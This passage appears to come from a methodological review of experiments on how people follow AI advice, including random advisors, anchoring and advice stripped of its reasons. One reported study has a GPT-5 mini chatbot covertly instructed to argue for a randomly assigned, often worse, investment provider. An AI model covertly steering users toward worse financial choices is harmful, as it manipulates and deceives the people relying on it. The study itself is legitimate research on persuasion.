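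Two further methods keep more features of a real advisor. In one, the experimenter picks a side at random and a capable system argues for it as well as it can. In the other, the experimenter starts from a good answer and shifts it by a fixed amount in a random direction. The shifted advice still carries information about the correct answer, so this advisor is not strictly random. Advice built from other people's answers is not strictly random either, because it contains whatever those people knew. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, for example, participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT, but the experimenters had built it from earlier participants' choices.

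### A robot that disagrees half the time

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) randomised whether the advisor agreed with the participant. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone that visited 12 sites. At each site they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

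The participant chose "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose and rated their confidence again. After a further comment from the robot, the participant fired a missile or withdrew. The robot disagreed on half the trials, regardless of the correct answer. The order of agreements and disagreements was fixed, but the photographs came in random order, so the robot's verdict on any given photograph was random.

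Participants never learned whether they had been right. When the robot introduced itself, it said that it could process this kind of image but could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. To make them take the task seriously, the experimenters had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
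| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
| Robot | Life-size humanoid, either in the room or projected on a screen | On-screen humanoid, talking machine, or machine that gave its verdicts in a text box |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
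| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's form made little difference. In the first experiment, people responded the same way to the physical robot and the projected one. In the second, they reversed 67.9% of identifications when the humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when the talking machine did, and 65.1% when the machine with the text box did.

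The drops in accuracy apply only to trials where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people kept nearly all their answers, so accuracy over all trials in the first experiment would have been about 63%.

When the robot disagreed with them, participants in the first experiment appear to have reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. Their accuracy after disagreement was 53.8%, but it would have dropped to 46% if they had reversed both equally often. If they started out as accurate on those trials as on the others, they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The robot disagreed with right and wrong answers equally often, so the difference came from the participants. They were also less sure of the answers they reversed. Their initial confidence averaged 49 for those answers and 66 for the ones they kept despite the robot's disagreement.

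Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust. They suggest that participants might reasonably have disregarded a robot that admitted it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. But 12 trials gave participants little chance to notice that the robot was guessing. An independent advisor with 80% accuracy would disagree with a person who is right 72.1% of the time on about 37% of trials. Six disagreements in 12 trials are only about 1.5 times as likely with a robot that is guessing as with one that is 80% accurate.

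Participants also had some reason to think the robot was better at the task than they were. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. By the Bayesian standard, a person who believes the robot's accuracy exceeds their own confidence should switch every time it disagrees, but participants kept their own answers about a third of the time. The experiments show that people defer heavily to a machine they have been told can do the job, but not that they defer more than their beliefs justified.

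### The missing second chance

Neither experiment has a group that answers twice without hearing from a robot. Some people in such a group would change their answers unprompted, especially as average initial confidence was only about 55 out of 100. The trials in which the robot agreed are a poor substitute, because agreement probably discourages people from changing their answers.

In the first experiment, the rate at which people reversed their answers was 57 percentage points higher when the robot disagreed than when it agreed, but the results don't show how much disagreement and agreement each contributed to that gap. If people left to themselves would reverse 10% of their answers, the robot's disagreement added about 48 points to the rate and its agreement subtracted about 9. If they would reverse only 2%, disagreement accounts for nearly the whole gap.

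In both experiments, people who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers when it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that participants changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot competent, rather than simply to conform. However, participants rated the robot's intelligence after the task, so those who had given way five or six times had a motive to rate it highly, if only to justify their choices. People may also find it more awkward to contradict an advisor that seems clever, so perceived intelligence could increase normative influence as well as trust. An experimenter could test whether giving way explains the higher ratings by describing the same robot as more capable to a randomly chosen group of participants than to the rest.

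### Guidance that is right half the time

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, instead fixed the accuracy of the advice at 50%. They showed 295 people 40 real and 40 AI-generated faces and asked whether each was real or generated. Each face came with a card that gave a prediction, which was right for half the real faces and half the generated ones. A second set of cards reversed the predictions, so each face appeared with a correct prediction for some participants and an incorrect one for others.

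According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, the cards cited "an algorithm trained to classify real and synthetic faces" for some participants and the predictions of 100 people with expertise in facial recognition for others.

On average, participants' answers matched 30.3 of the 40 correct cards and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. But people who ignored the cards would produce much the same pattern. According to the paper, an earlier group that judged such faces without guidance was 67% accurate. Someone with that accuracy who never read a card would match, on average, 26.8 of the correct ones and 13.2 of the incorrect ones, a gap of 13.6, which is slightly more than the observed 13.0.

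The acceptance rate in *Beyond AI advice*, which measures how much advice reduces disagreement, is more informative here. Without guidance, 33% of answers would have disagreed with the correct cards. With guidance, 24% did, so people accepted about 27% of the corrections open to them. For the incorrect cards, disagreement fell from 67% to 57%, an acceptance rate of 15%, so by this measure people were somewhat selective.

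That conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. The paper also reports that people in the earlier work had classified the 80 chosen faces correctly about 71% of the time. Using 71% instead of 67% changes the acceptance rates to 16% for correct cards and 20% for incorrect ones, so people would have followed incorrect cards slightly more readily than correct ones. A group from the same participant pool, judging the same faces without cards, would have settled which baseline to use.

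The usual way of calculating this rate can also overstate the influence of random advice. *Beyond AI advice* calculates it question by question and records any movement away from the AI as zero. Even if people ignored random advice, their answers would still move slightly towards or away from it by chance. Counting only the movements towards the advice would make people appear to have followed it.

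Overall accuracy was 66%, close to the 67% baseline, but this does not show that the cards had little effect. Following random guidance corrects some errors and creates others, so it can change many answers while barely changing average accuracy. Participants' own reports were also an unreliable measure of the cards' influence. Those who said they had always used the cards matched only 49.7 of the 80 on average.

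Pearson and colleagues found far less influence than Holbrook and colleagues did. One likely reason is that Pearson's participants could check the card against a face that stayed in view, while the drone operators had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol. The procedures also differed in that Pearson's participants saw the card along with the face and never gave a first answer that they would have to abandon.

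People matched 48.4 of the predictions on cards credited to the algorithm and 46.9 of those on cards credited to humans, which was not a significant difference. The human cards cited a hundred experts, though, so the result doesn't show that people trust an algorithm as much as one ordinary person. On one of two attitude scales, people with more favourable views of AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. This relationship was significant among those who saw the algorithm's cards but not among those who saw the human cards. Pearson and colleagues infer that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. The inference is weak without a direct test of the difference between the groups, because a relationship can easily be significant in one group and not in another by chance.

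### Random shifts to good advice

Vodrahalli and colleagues, whose participants trusted AI more for some tasks and people more for others, created advice by averaging the answers of about 50 people who had worked unaided, then randomly altering the result. Half the time they left the average unchanged. A quarter of the time they moved it towards the correct end of the scale by 20% of the scale's width, and a quarter of the time they moved it the same distance the other way. The resulting advice was right between 73% and 81% of the time, depending on the task, compared with between 66% and 73% for participants' own first answers.

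Shifting advice at random gives experimenters another way to estimate its weight. Suppose the original advice is 60 on a scale of 100, and it is randomly raised to 80 for some participants and lowered to 40 for others. If the two groups' final answers differ by 16 points on average, the weight is 16 divided by the 40-point gap in advice, or 0.4. Because the groups were assigned at random, their first answers should be the same on average. The calculation works even for people whose first answer equalled the advice, for whom the usual formula is undefined. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the shifts only to vary the advice and to keep its accuracy near the announced 80%.

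The main comparison was between labels. A person counted as responding if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width.

| Task | Responded to "human" advice | Responded to "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognising cities | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Guessing incomes | 41.8% | 47.5% |

Among people who changed their answers, the label did not significantly affect how much they changed them. The source's reputation mainly affected whether people used the advice at all, as in the reanalysis by Himmelstein and Budescu.

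The advice was good, so responding to it usually helped. Accuracy in dating paintings rose by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label and 7.1 with the human label. The experiment isolates the effect of a reputation, but because the advice was good, it can't show whether people would follow wrong advice from an advisor with the same reputation as readily as people followed the robot.

The effect of the label may also depend on expertise. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy skin lesions and gave them advice from a real AI model that was right 83.3% of the time. The doctors responded to 29.7% of the advice labelled AI and 29.8% of the advice labelled human. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest difference.

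### A chatbot that argues for a random side

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a study from the University of Bayreuth, randomised the side that a chatbot argued for. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units per period to put into an index fund, for six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the fund at the end. Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. Before any growth in the index, each period's contribution is worth

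(contribution − purchase charge) × (1 − final fee)

A contribution of 50 gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 with A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 with B. A contribution of 100 gives 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. B becomes the better provider above about 66.7 units. Growth in the index multiplies both results equally, so the same provider is better for a given investor whatever the market does and however the investor feels about risk. Each choice therefore has a right answer, which is often not the case in real financial advice.

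Investors could exchange up to ten messages with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The chatbot was instructed to promote one of two providers, chosen by a random draw, and investors did not know about this instruction. It was also given the fees and the investor's contribution. When the experimenters asked the model which provider was better, without telling it to promote either, it answered correctly 99% of the time. Unlike the robot in the drone experiments, the chatbot gave reasons that investors could examine. Other investors heard from human advisors, who earned a commission if the investor chose the provider that the draw had assigned to the advisor.

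Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. With advice, the share depended on which provider the advisor promoted.

| Advisor | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without professional experience | 80.1% | 48.8% |
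| Professional financial advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot's randomly drawn advice shifted its clients' choices by 52.8 percentage points (87.2% versus 34.4%). As in the face study, averaging the two figures would hide this effect, because their midpoint is 60.8%, close to the figure for no advice. Investors in the bank condition followed the chatbot just as much, even though they knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice.

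The group without advice allows good and bad advice to be assessed separately. When the neutral chatbot promoted the better provider, 12.8% of investors chose the worse one, compared with 36.3% without advice, an acceptance rate of 65%. When it promoted the worse provider, 34.4% chose the better one, compared with 63.7% without advice, an acceptance rate of 46%. Investors therefore resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice, but not nearly enough to protect them. Even among those who contributed 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider.

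The comparison between the two sides is stronger evidence than the comparison with no advice, because the side was assigned at random within each condition. The conditions ran one after another on different days in April and May 2026, and their investors differed in some respects, although adjusting for these differences changed the estimates little.

Choosing an advisor's side at random also can't show why investors moved. They may have deferred to the chatbot or been convinced by its arguments. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read the transcripts and rate each advisor's persuasiveness from 1 to 9. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the human advisors 4.73. Controlling for this score reduced the chatbots' advantage in steering investors from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, though a significant gap remained in some versions of the analysis. This suggests that the chatbots argued better,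 but the same model had written the chatbots' messages and may have rated its own style more highly. Even accurate ratings would not show that investors had weighed the arguments, since a fluent case can also make an advisor seem worth deferring to.

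## Advice that people are told is worthless

When people believe that a random advisor is competent, their estimates may move towards its advice because they trust it, because the number acts as an anchor, or both. Comparing a random advisor with a competent one doesn't separate trust from anchoring, because either can affect estimates in both conditions. An experimenter can separate them by showing the same number but telling participants that it carries no information, which removes the reason for trust but leaves any anchoring in place.

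This works best for numerical estimates, because even a small influence can shift a number. In a choice between two options, such as "enemy" or "ally", a small influence would change the answers only of people who were already close to switching.

### Anchoring by numbers from wheels and telephones

Psychologists demonstrated anchoring long before they connected it with advice. Collins gives the example of asking half an audience whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 45 when he died, and the other half whether he was older or younger than 75. When both halves then estimate his age at death, those who heard 45 tend to give lower answers. Some demonstrations are better controlled than this one, in which listeners could reasonably suppose that the questioner chose the number for a reason, much as participants could reasonably believe a random advisor's cover story.

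Tversky and Kahneman largely removed that possibility in 1974 by using a wheel marked from 0 to 100 that they had secretly rigged to stop at 10 or 65. After watching the spin, people said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The 20-point gap in estimates is 0.36 of the 55-point gap between the anchors. This ratio isn't comparable to the average weight of advice, 0.39, even though the values are close, because people in a judge-advisor experiment have already committed themselves to an answer before they see the advice. The people watching the wheel had not yet given an estimate, and they had to compare the number with the truth before giving one.

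The effect of an irrelevant number also varies widely between studies. Chapman and Johnson (1999) describe a demonstration in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, then considered whether Attila the Hun was defeated before or after that year. The phone numbers strongly influenced their estimates of the actual date, which was 451. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* used phone numbers as anchors for the number of countries in Africa, but the anchors explained only about 2% of the variation in students' estimates and had no detectable effect on online workers. Some participants had probably looked up the answer, since 9.4% of the workers and 4.8% of the students gave exactly the right number. Experimenters therefore have to measure anchoring in their own task rather than rely on a figure from another study.

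### Estimates that move towards useless advice

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) tested for anchoring within the judge-advisor procedure. In four experiments, people received advice that they were told was useless. They should have given it a weight of zero, but they systematically adjusted their estimates towards it.

Some participants might have used the advice deliberately, perhaps because they thought a poor hint was better than none. The shift remained when Schultze and colleagues controlled for this, which suggests that people moved further than they meant to. They also found that the part of the adjustment due to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice. If so, an experimenter can measure anchoring with useless advice and subtract it from the response to useful advice.

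An earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"; Schultze, 2010), describes a particularly strong warning. Participants were told that the advice consisted of random numbers generated by a computer and had no validity whatsoever. They gave much more weight to advice from supposedly competent advisors, but still gave the random numbers some weight.

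Schultze offers two explanations. One is that people wrongly thought the numbers had some validity, which is the misplaced trust that the disclaimer was supposed to remove. The other is that people considered whether a number might be right and recalled facts that fitted it, which is a form of anchoring. For example, someone who is estimating the length of a river and sees "3,000 km" may start thinking of all the countries the river crosses.

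Psychologists still disagree about how anchoring works. A long-standing theory is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. However, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in this one-directional way. An experimenter can measure how much a worthless number shifts people's estimates without knowing why it does, but not knowing why makes it harder to predict whether the shift will be the same when people take the number seriously.

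### The same number as advice and as an arbitrary figure

In four experiments reported in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) presented the same figures either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still systematically affected their final judgments. It mattered whether the advice concerned the item people were judging, but describing its source as a person or a computer made no difference.

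People's confidence was related to how far they moved towards a figure when it was advice, but not when it was an arbitrary anchor. Hütter and Fiedler take this as a sign that people did not consider the anchors informative. The result helps to rule out the possibility that participants treated the anchors as weak advice, since confidence should then have been related to movement in both conditions. The evidence isn't decisive, because people moved less towards the anchors, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

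Suppose people give a number a weight of 0.35 when it is advice from an AI and 0.12 when the experimenter calls it arbitrary.

effect of the number's status as advice = 0.35 − 0.12 = 0.23

A person who first says 40 and then sees 60 ends up, on average, at 47 in the advice condition and at 42.4 in the arbitrary condition. About a third of the seven-point shift in the advice condition (2.4 points) would have happened even if the person had thought the number meaningless, and the other 4.6 points depend on the number being advice.

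The 0.23 includes the effect of everything that distinguishes advice from an arbitrary number, such as any justified response to a reliable source, so it does not measure excessive deference. If the AI's advice deserves a weight of 0.8, people who move 0.35 of the way toward it are moving too little, even with anchoring adding to their movement.

### When the subtraction misleads

The subtraction assumes that participants believe the disclaimer. Suppose that one in five participants doesn't, and responds to the "arbitrary" number exactly as to advice, with a weight of 0.35. The average of 0.12 then breaks down as

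0.12 = 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × pull on the people who believe the disclaimer

which gives a pull of about 0.06, half the apparent figure. The number's status as advice would then account for 0.29 of the movement instead of 0.23. Participants may also wonder why an experimenter would show them a useless number and conclude that they are supposed to use it.

Treffenstädt describes a suggestion by Harvey and Fischer that people move a token distance towards advice so that the advisor will remain willing to help. If a worthless number comes from an advisor who is openly guessing, people may still move towards it out of courtesy, and the experimenter will mistake this for anchoring and include it in the 0.12. People have no reason to be polite to a random number generator, so if one is the baseline for a humanlike chatbot, any courtesy towards the chatbot becomes part of the 0.23.

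The two processes may also interact. Advice from a trusted source may prompt people to search their memory harder for facts that fit the number, which would make the pull larger than 0.12. Or people who think carefully about the advice may be less susceptible to anchoring, which would make it smaller. Schultze and colleagues found that anchoring does not depend on advice quality, which is evidence against a strong interaction.

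Even when the subtraction gives the right average, it can misdescribe individuals. In *Information Uptake* (Schweickart, 2015), people estimated the populations of countries, saw figures for some of them from sources that varied in credibility, and then estimated all the populations again. They used figures from credible sources more, mainly because they adopted them outright more often. In the invented example, the average weight would also be 0.35 if 26% of people adopted the advice completely and the other 74% gave it only the 0.12 weight that an arbitrary number gets. The advice label would then have a large effect on about a quarter of the participants and none on the rest. Experimenters should therefore compare the spread of responses as well as the averages.

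People in the same experiments rejected the figures more often when their own earlier estimates were readily available. If participants can see their first answers in only one condition, subtracting one condition's result from the other's will mix the effect of seeing those answers with the effect of the label.

Schweickart also challenges the idea that numbers influence people automatically. In the last of the four experiments, people revised their estimates after seeing advice and later tried to remember their first answers. Those memories were biased only when people had used the advice. If a number influenced everyone who saw it, we would expect some bias even in people who rejected the advice. But those people were probably surer of their first answers, and so may have remembered them better anyway. The result gives some reason to doubt that every small shift toward advice is involuntary,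 but it does not refute the experiments with useless advice.

### Guesses that don't depend on beliefs about the advisor

Instead of telling participants that the advice is worthless, an experimenter can ask them how good they think it is and see whether those who think it poor still follow it. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) concludes that advice influenced people's guesses regardless of what they believed about its quality, even though correct guesses earned money. However, in the task they used, this result could arise without any anchoring.

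The 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball that a computer had drawn from a jar of ten. Six or seven of the balls were green, depending on the group, and the rest were blue. A cartoon robot advised "green" or "blue". Each robot was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). Participants knew all this. Overall, a robot's advice was right 75% of the time, so it was far from worthless.

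A robot that says "blue" is slightly more likely to be defective, because blue is the less common colour. The chance that the robot is perfect should fall from 50% to 44% with six green balls, and to 38% with seven. Yet about half of the 99 participants who reported their beliefs during the task gave the same probability whichever colour the robot said. Participants generally followed the advice anyway, though they followed "green" more readily than "blue".

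They were right to do so. If the robot is perfect, the ball is the colour it names. If the robot is defective, its message says nothing about the ball, and the chance of blue is just the share of blue balls in the jar. For someone who has heard "blue" with six green balls in the jar, and who puts the probability of a perfect robot at q,

probability of blue = q + (1 − q) × 0.4

This is above one half whenever q is above 17%, or above 29% with seven green balls. Two participants who believed the robot was 30% and 70% likely to be perfect should therefore both have guessed blue. When such a wide range of beliefs justifies the same guess, rational people's guesses can be unrelated to their beliefs.

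Purchases of advice are better evidence that people neglected the advisor's quality. For each jar, participants made a second guess, on a new ball, and in most rounds they could buy the same robot's advice for 5 points. A correct guess was worth 500. They bought the advice only about half the time, and those who thought more highly of the robot were no more likely to buy it. Groups who had to state their beliefs about the robot bought advice about 8 percentage points less often than groups who did not. The groups took part at different times, so the comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that asking people about an advisor's quality may change how they treat its advice.

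This task would test how people respond to worthless advice if the experimenters told participants that every robot was defective. The best guess would then always be green, so participants who guessed blue more often after hearing "blue" than after hearing "green" would be responding to a recommendation they had no reason to use.

### Whether following useful AI advice is anchoring bias

Researchers who study AI advice often call any movement towards the advice "anchoring". *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, measures the anchoring effect by the weight of advice. It cites an experiment in which general practitioners gave an AI's assessments of cancer risk an average weight of about 0.54, and interprets this as a moderate anchoring effect. But if the doctors' errors and the system's were independent, 0.54 would be the right weight for a system whose error variance was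 about 85% of the doctors'.

Collins objects to this use of the term. People valuing a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra room, and people with good reason to think an AI is accurate can sensibly start from its recommendation.

The criticism also applies to another experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who again told workers that the AI was 85% accurate. They gave workers between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction and reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions. Workers with the most time were more likely to reject the reversed predictions, as expected if they were gradually adjusting away from an anchor. Collins points out that they may instead have deferred to the AI unless they noticed a clear reason not to, and more time would also have helped them notice one. The experiment could not distinguish between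 these explanations because it recorded only whether workers agreed with the AI.

"Anchoring" is ambiguous in another way too. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes a theory that people discount advice because they anchor on their own first estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* instead treats a higher weight on advice as more anchoring. Researchers who use the term therefore need to say whether the anchor is the person's first estimate or the advice.

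Collins also argues that people more often move too little towards an AI's advice than too far. The evidence for this is good when the advice is useful. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from advice, even though they learned after each question whether they had been right. They trusted their own judgment more than the advisor's even when the two were equally accurate.

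Following advice is not in itself evidence of anchoring, but anchoring may still play a part, because people also move towards numbers they have been told are useless. When the advice is good, this pull may help. If a person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and an advisor's have a standard deviation of 10, giving the advice a weight of 0.35 leaves a final error of about 13.5. Ignoring the irrelevant pull would be more rational, but without the 0.12 that comes from anchoring, the weight would fall to 0.23 and the error would rise to about 15.6.

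Rastogi and colleagues could have tested their explanation by showing the same predictions to another group of workers and telling them that each came from a coin toss. If those workers had agreed with the predictions more often than chance and their own knowledge would explain, that would have been evidence of an effect like anchoring. Any further agreement among the workers who were told the predictions were "85% accurate" would have been a response to that claim.

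## Recommendations with the reasons taken out

Experimenters can withhold the reasons for a recommendation while leaving people's grounds for trusting the advisor in place, unlike when they tell people that the advice is worthless. Two groups receive the same recommendation from the same AI, but only one receives an argument for it. If the argument is what changes people's minds, that group should shift further toward the recommendation. If both groups shift equally, the argument seems to have been unnecessary, and deference becomes a more likely explanation.

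Deleting an argument also shortens the advice, and a long message may persuade people because it looks thorough or keeps them thinking about the question longer. A careful experimenter therefore replaces the argument with filler of the same length, such as a neutral restatement of the question. Giving another group the recommendation with absurd reasons can show whether people pay any attention to the justification.

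### Everyday dilemmas with good, absent and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues worked up to this design over three studies in the UK, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. Participants used a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic) to mark what should be done.

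In Study 1, 189 people judged six dilemmas, reading four sentences of advice before each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the experimenters told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The label did not significantly change this gap, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. But going by the reported statistics, the label could have changed the gap by as much as 9 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

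Study 2 tested whether an AI's earlier performance affects its influence. Each of the 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, along with some filler questions. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which they were told was an experimental system that needed fine-tuning. It was GPT-4o, instructed to give either useful advice or advice that only looked useful. One participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share and was advised to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the absurd version's at −33. Everyone then saw sensible advice from Study 1, presented as AdviceAI's, and judged their first dilemma again.

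Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale, counting movement in either direction, including away from the advice. In the paper's statistical model, the net movement after selfish advice was about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the AI had been useful or absurd. After altruistic advice, people moved about 6 points the other way if the AI had been useful and 11 if it had been absurd. The direction of the advice made a difference of 24 points for the useful AI and 29 for the absurd one.

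Landes and colleagues detected no effect of the AI's earlier quality, and this null result is more informative than the one in Study 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points less influence for the absurd AI than for the useful one to 15 points more. A bad record therefore probably reduced the AI's influence by no more than about a fifth. But the sensible final advice also raised people's ratings of the absurd AI's quality from −33 to about 1, still well below the useful AI's 31. Some people may have concluded that the system had started working.

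These results could mean that people judged the reasons on their merits, or that they deferred to any advice that looked competent. Study 3 was meant to separate these explanations by removing the good reasons. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and then received a selfish recommendation. One group saw the same good reasons as before. Another saw a blunt recommendation followed by a flat restatement of the dilemma. A third saw absurd reasons, such as that "laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated".

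People who saw no reasons moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while people who saw absurd reasons moved 6.9 points away from it. The good-reasons and no-reasons groups together moved an average of 8.4 points towards it, which implies about 9.9 points for good reasons if the groups were the same size. The difference of roughly 3 points between these two groups was not statistically significant.

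Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if they notice nothing wrong. They had not predicted the reversal after absurd reasons and advise caution about it. Participants described their own behaviour differently. Those who saw good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, and participants in general tended to disagree that the AI's recommendation was itself a reason to change an answer.

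### The trolley problem with and without an argument

*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports a similar conclusion from a more dramatic dilemma. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed people one of these answers before asking them about the trolley problem. In this dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in another version, pushes a stranger off a bridge to stop it.

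The advice shifted judgments in both versions and reversed the majority view in the bridge version. Of the participants, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice, but the judgments participants said they would have made still differed with the advice they had read.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether the arguments were responsible by deleting them from two of the answers. It kept the wording of the recommendation and named either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor" as the source. The analysis covers 1,269 people, who judged only the bridge version.

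| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The bare recommendations were at least as influential as the ones with arguments. If the groups compared were of similar size, a rough 95% interval for the effect of adding an argument, averaged over the two sources, runs from narrowing the gap by 16 points to widening it by 3. A large benefit from these arguments is therefore unlikely. The experimenters did not match the two forms for length, but this could have hidden a benefit only if shorter recommendations were more persuasive, perhaps because they looked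 more decisive.

The choice of participants is a more serious problem. Both trolley studies kept only people who correctly identified the advisor and the advice afterwards. In the earlier study, that was 767 out of 1,851. People who ignore advice may be more likely to forget it, so excluding them may exaggerate its influence. The exclusions could also distort the comparison if an argument made the recommendation easier or harder to remember.

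Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice, with or without reasons, because it relieves them of a distressing choice between two bad outcomes. The version published in 2026, *Justification optional*, suggests only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

The paper also argues that people justify their choice after making it. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the advisor's moral authority lower than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6). Yet they rated the same text as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues think they made up for the advisor's lack of authority by persuading themselves that the advice was sound. The paper rejects the alternative, that people followed the advice because they found it plausible, partly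 on the grounds that random assignment would have to have failed. That doesn't follow, because the ChatGPT label could itself make a text seem more plausible. The paper's better evidence is that people found advice with an argument more plausible than advice without one, but were no more likely to follow it.

The experiment doesn't test whether people follow bare recommendations to escape a distressing dilemma, because everyone faced the same one. If relief from distress is the cause, bare recommendations should have less influence on easier choices. The laptop question is hardly distressing, yet people who saw a bare recommendation still changed their answers, so relief is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

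### An earlier test with health claims

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had already varied an AI's justifications on factual questions in *Right, No Matter Why*. They asked 300 people to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated fact-checking system then called each statement true or false, and was wrong about half of them. Some participants saw only this verdict. Others also saw an explanation, either a plausible one written by ChatGPT or a poor one that was vague, irrelevant or supported a different conclusion.

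Between 43% and 67% of people, depending on the statement, moved towards a verdict given without an explanation. Adding a poor explanation made little difference, while adding a plausible one increased the effect. Sergeeva and colleagues concluded that the quality of the explanation matters much less than receiving any advice, and proposed that all later studies of advice from language models use unexplained verdicts as their baseline.

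The proposal is sensible, but the paper's figures don't support the conclusion. Averaged over the ten statements, the bare verdict shifted ratings by about 2.7 points, and a plausible explanation added another 2.0, an addition that was statistically significant for six statements. The system was wrong about five statements, and participants' average rating started on the correct side for three of them. Plausible explanations moved all three averages to the wrong side, while bare verdicts moved none of them across.

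### Whether equal movement shows deference

The reasons-removed design is evidence of deference only if the reasons made little difference, and a non-significant result doesn't establish that. The figures reported for Study 3 imply a 95% interval for the effect of good reasons from about 1 point less movement to 7 points more. At the upper end, good reasons would have doubled the effect of a bare recommendation. Landes and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in final answers, which is nearly 9 points, more than the bare recommendation's entire effect. Comparing each person's answers before and after the advice made the study more sensitive than that, but showing that the reasons made little difference would take an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is too small to matter.

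Landes and colleagues sometimes write that they found "no evidence of a difference", which is accurate. At other times they write that advice with good reasons was "just as persuasive", which is a stronger claim than their data support. The 2026 trolley paper they cite does help their case, because its interval includes at most a small benefit from the arguments, but it covers only one dilemma and two short arguments.

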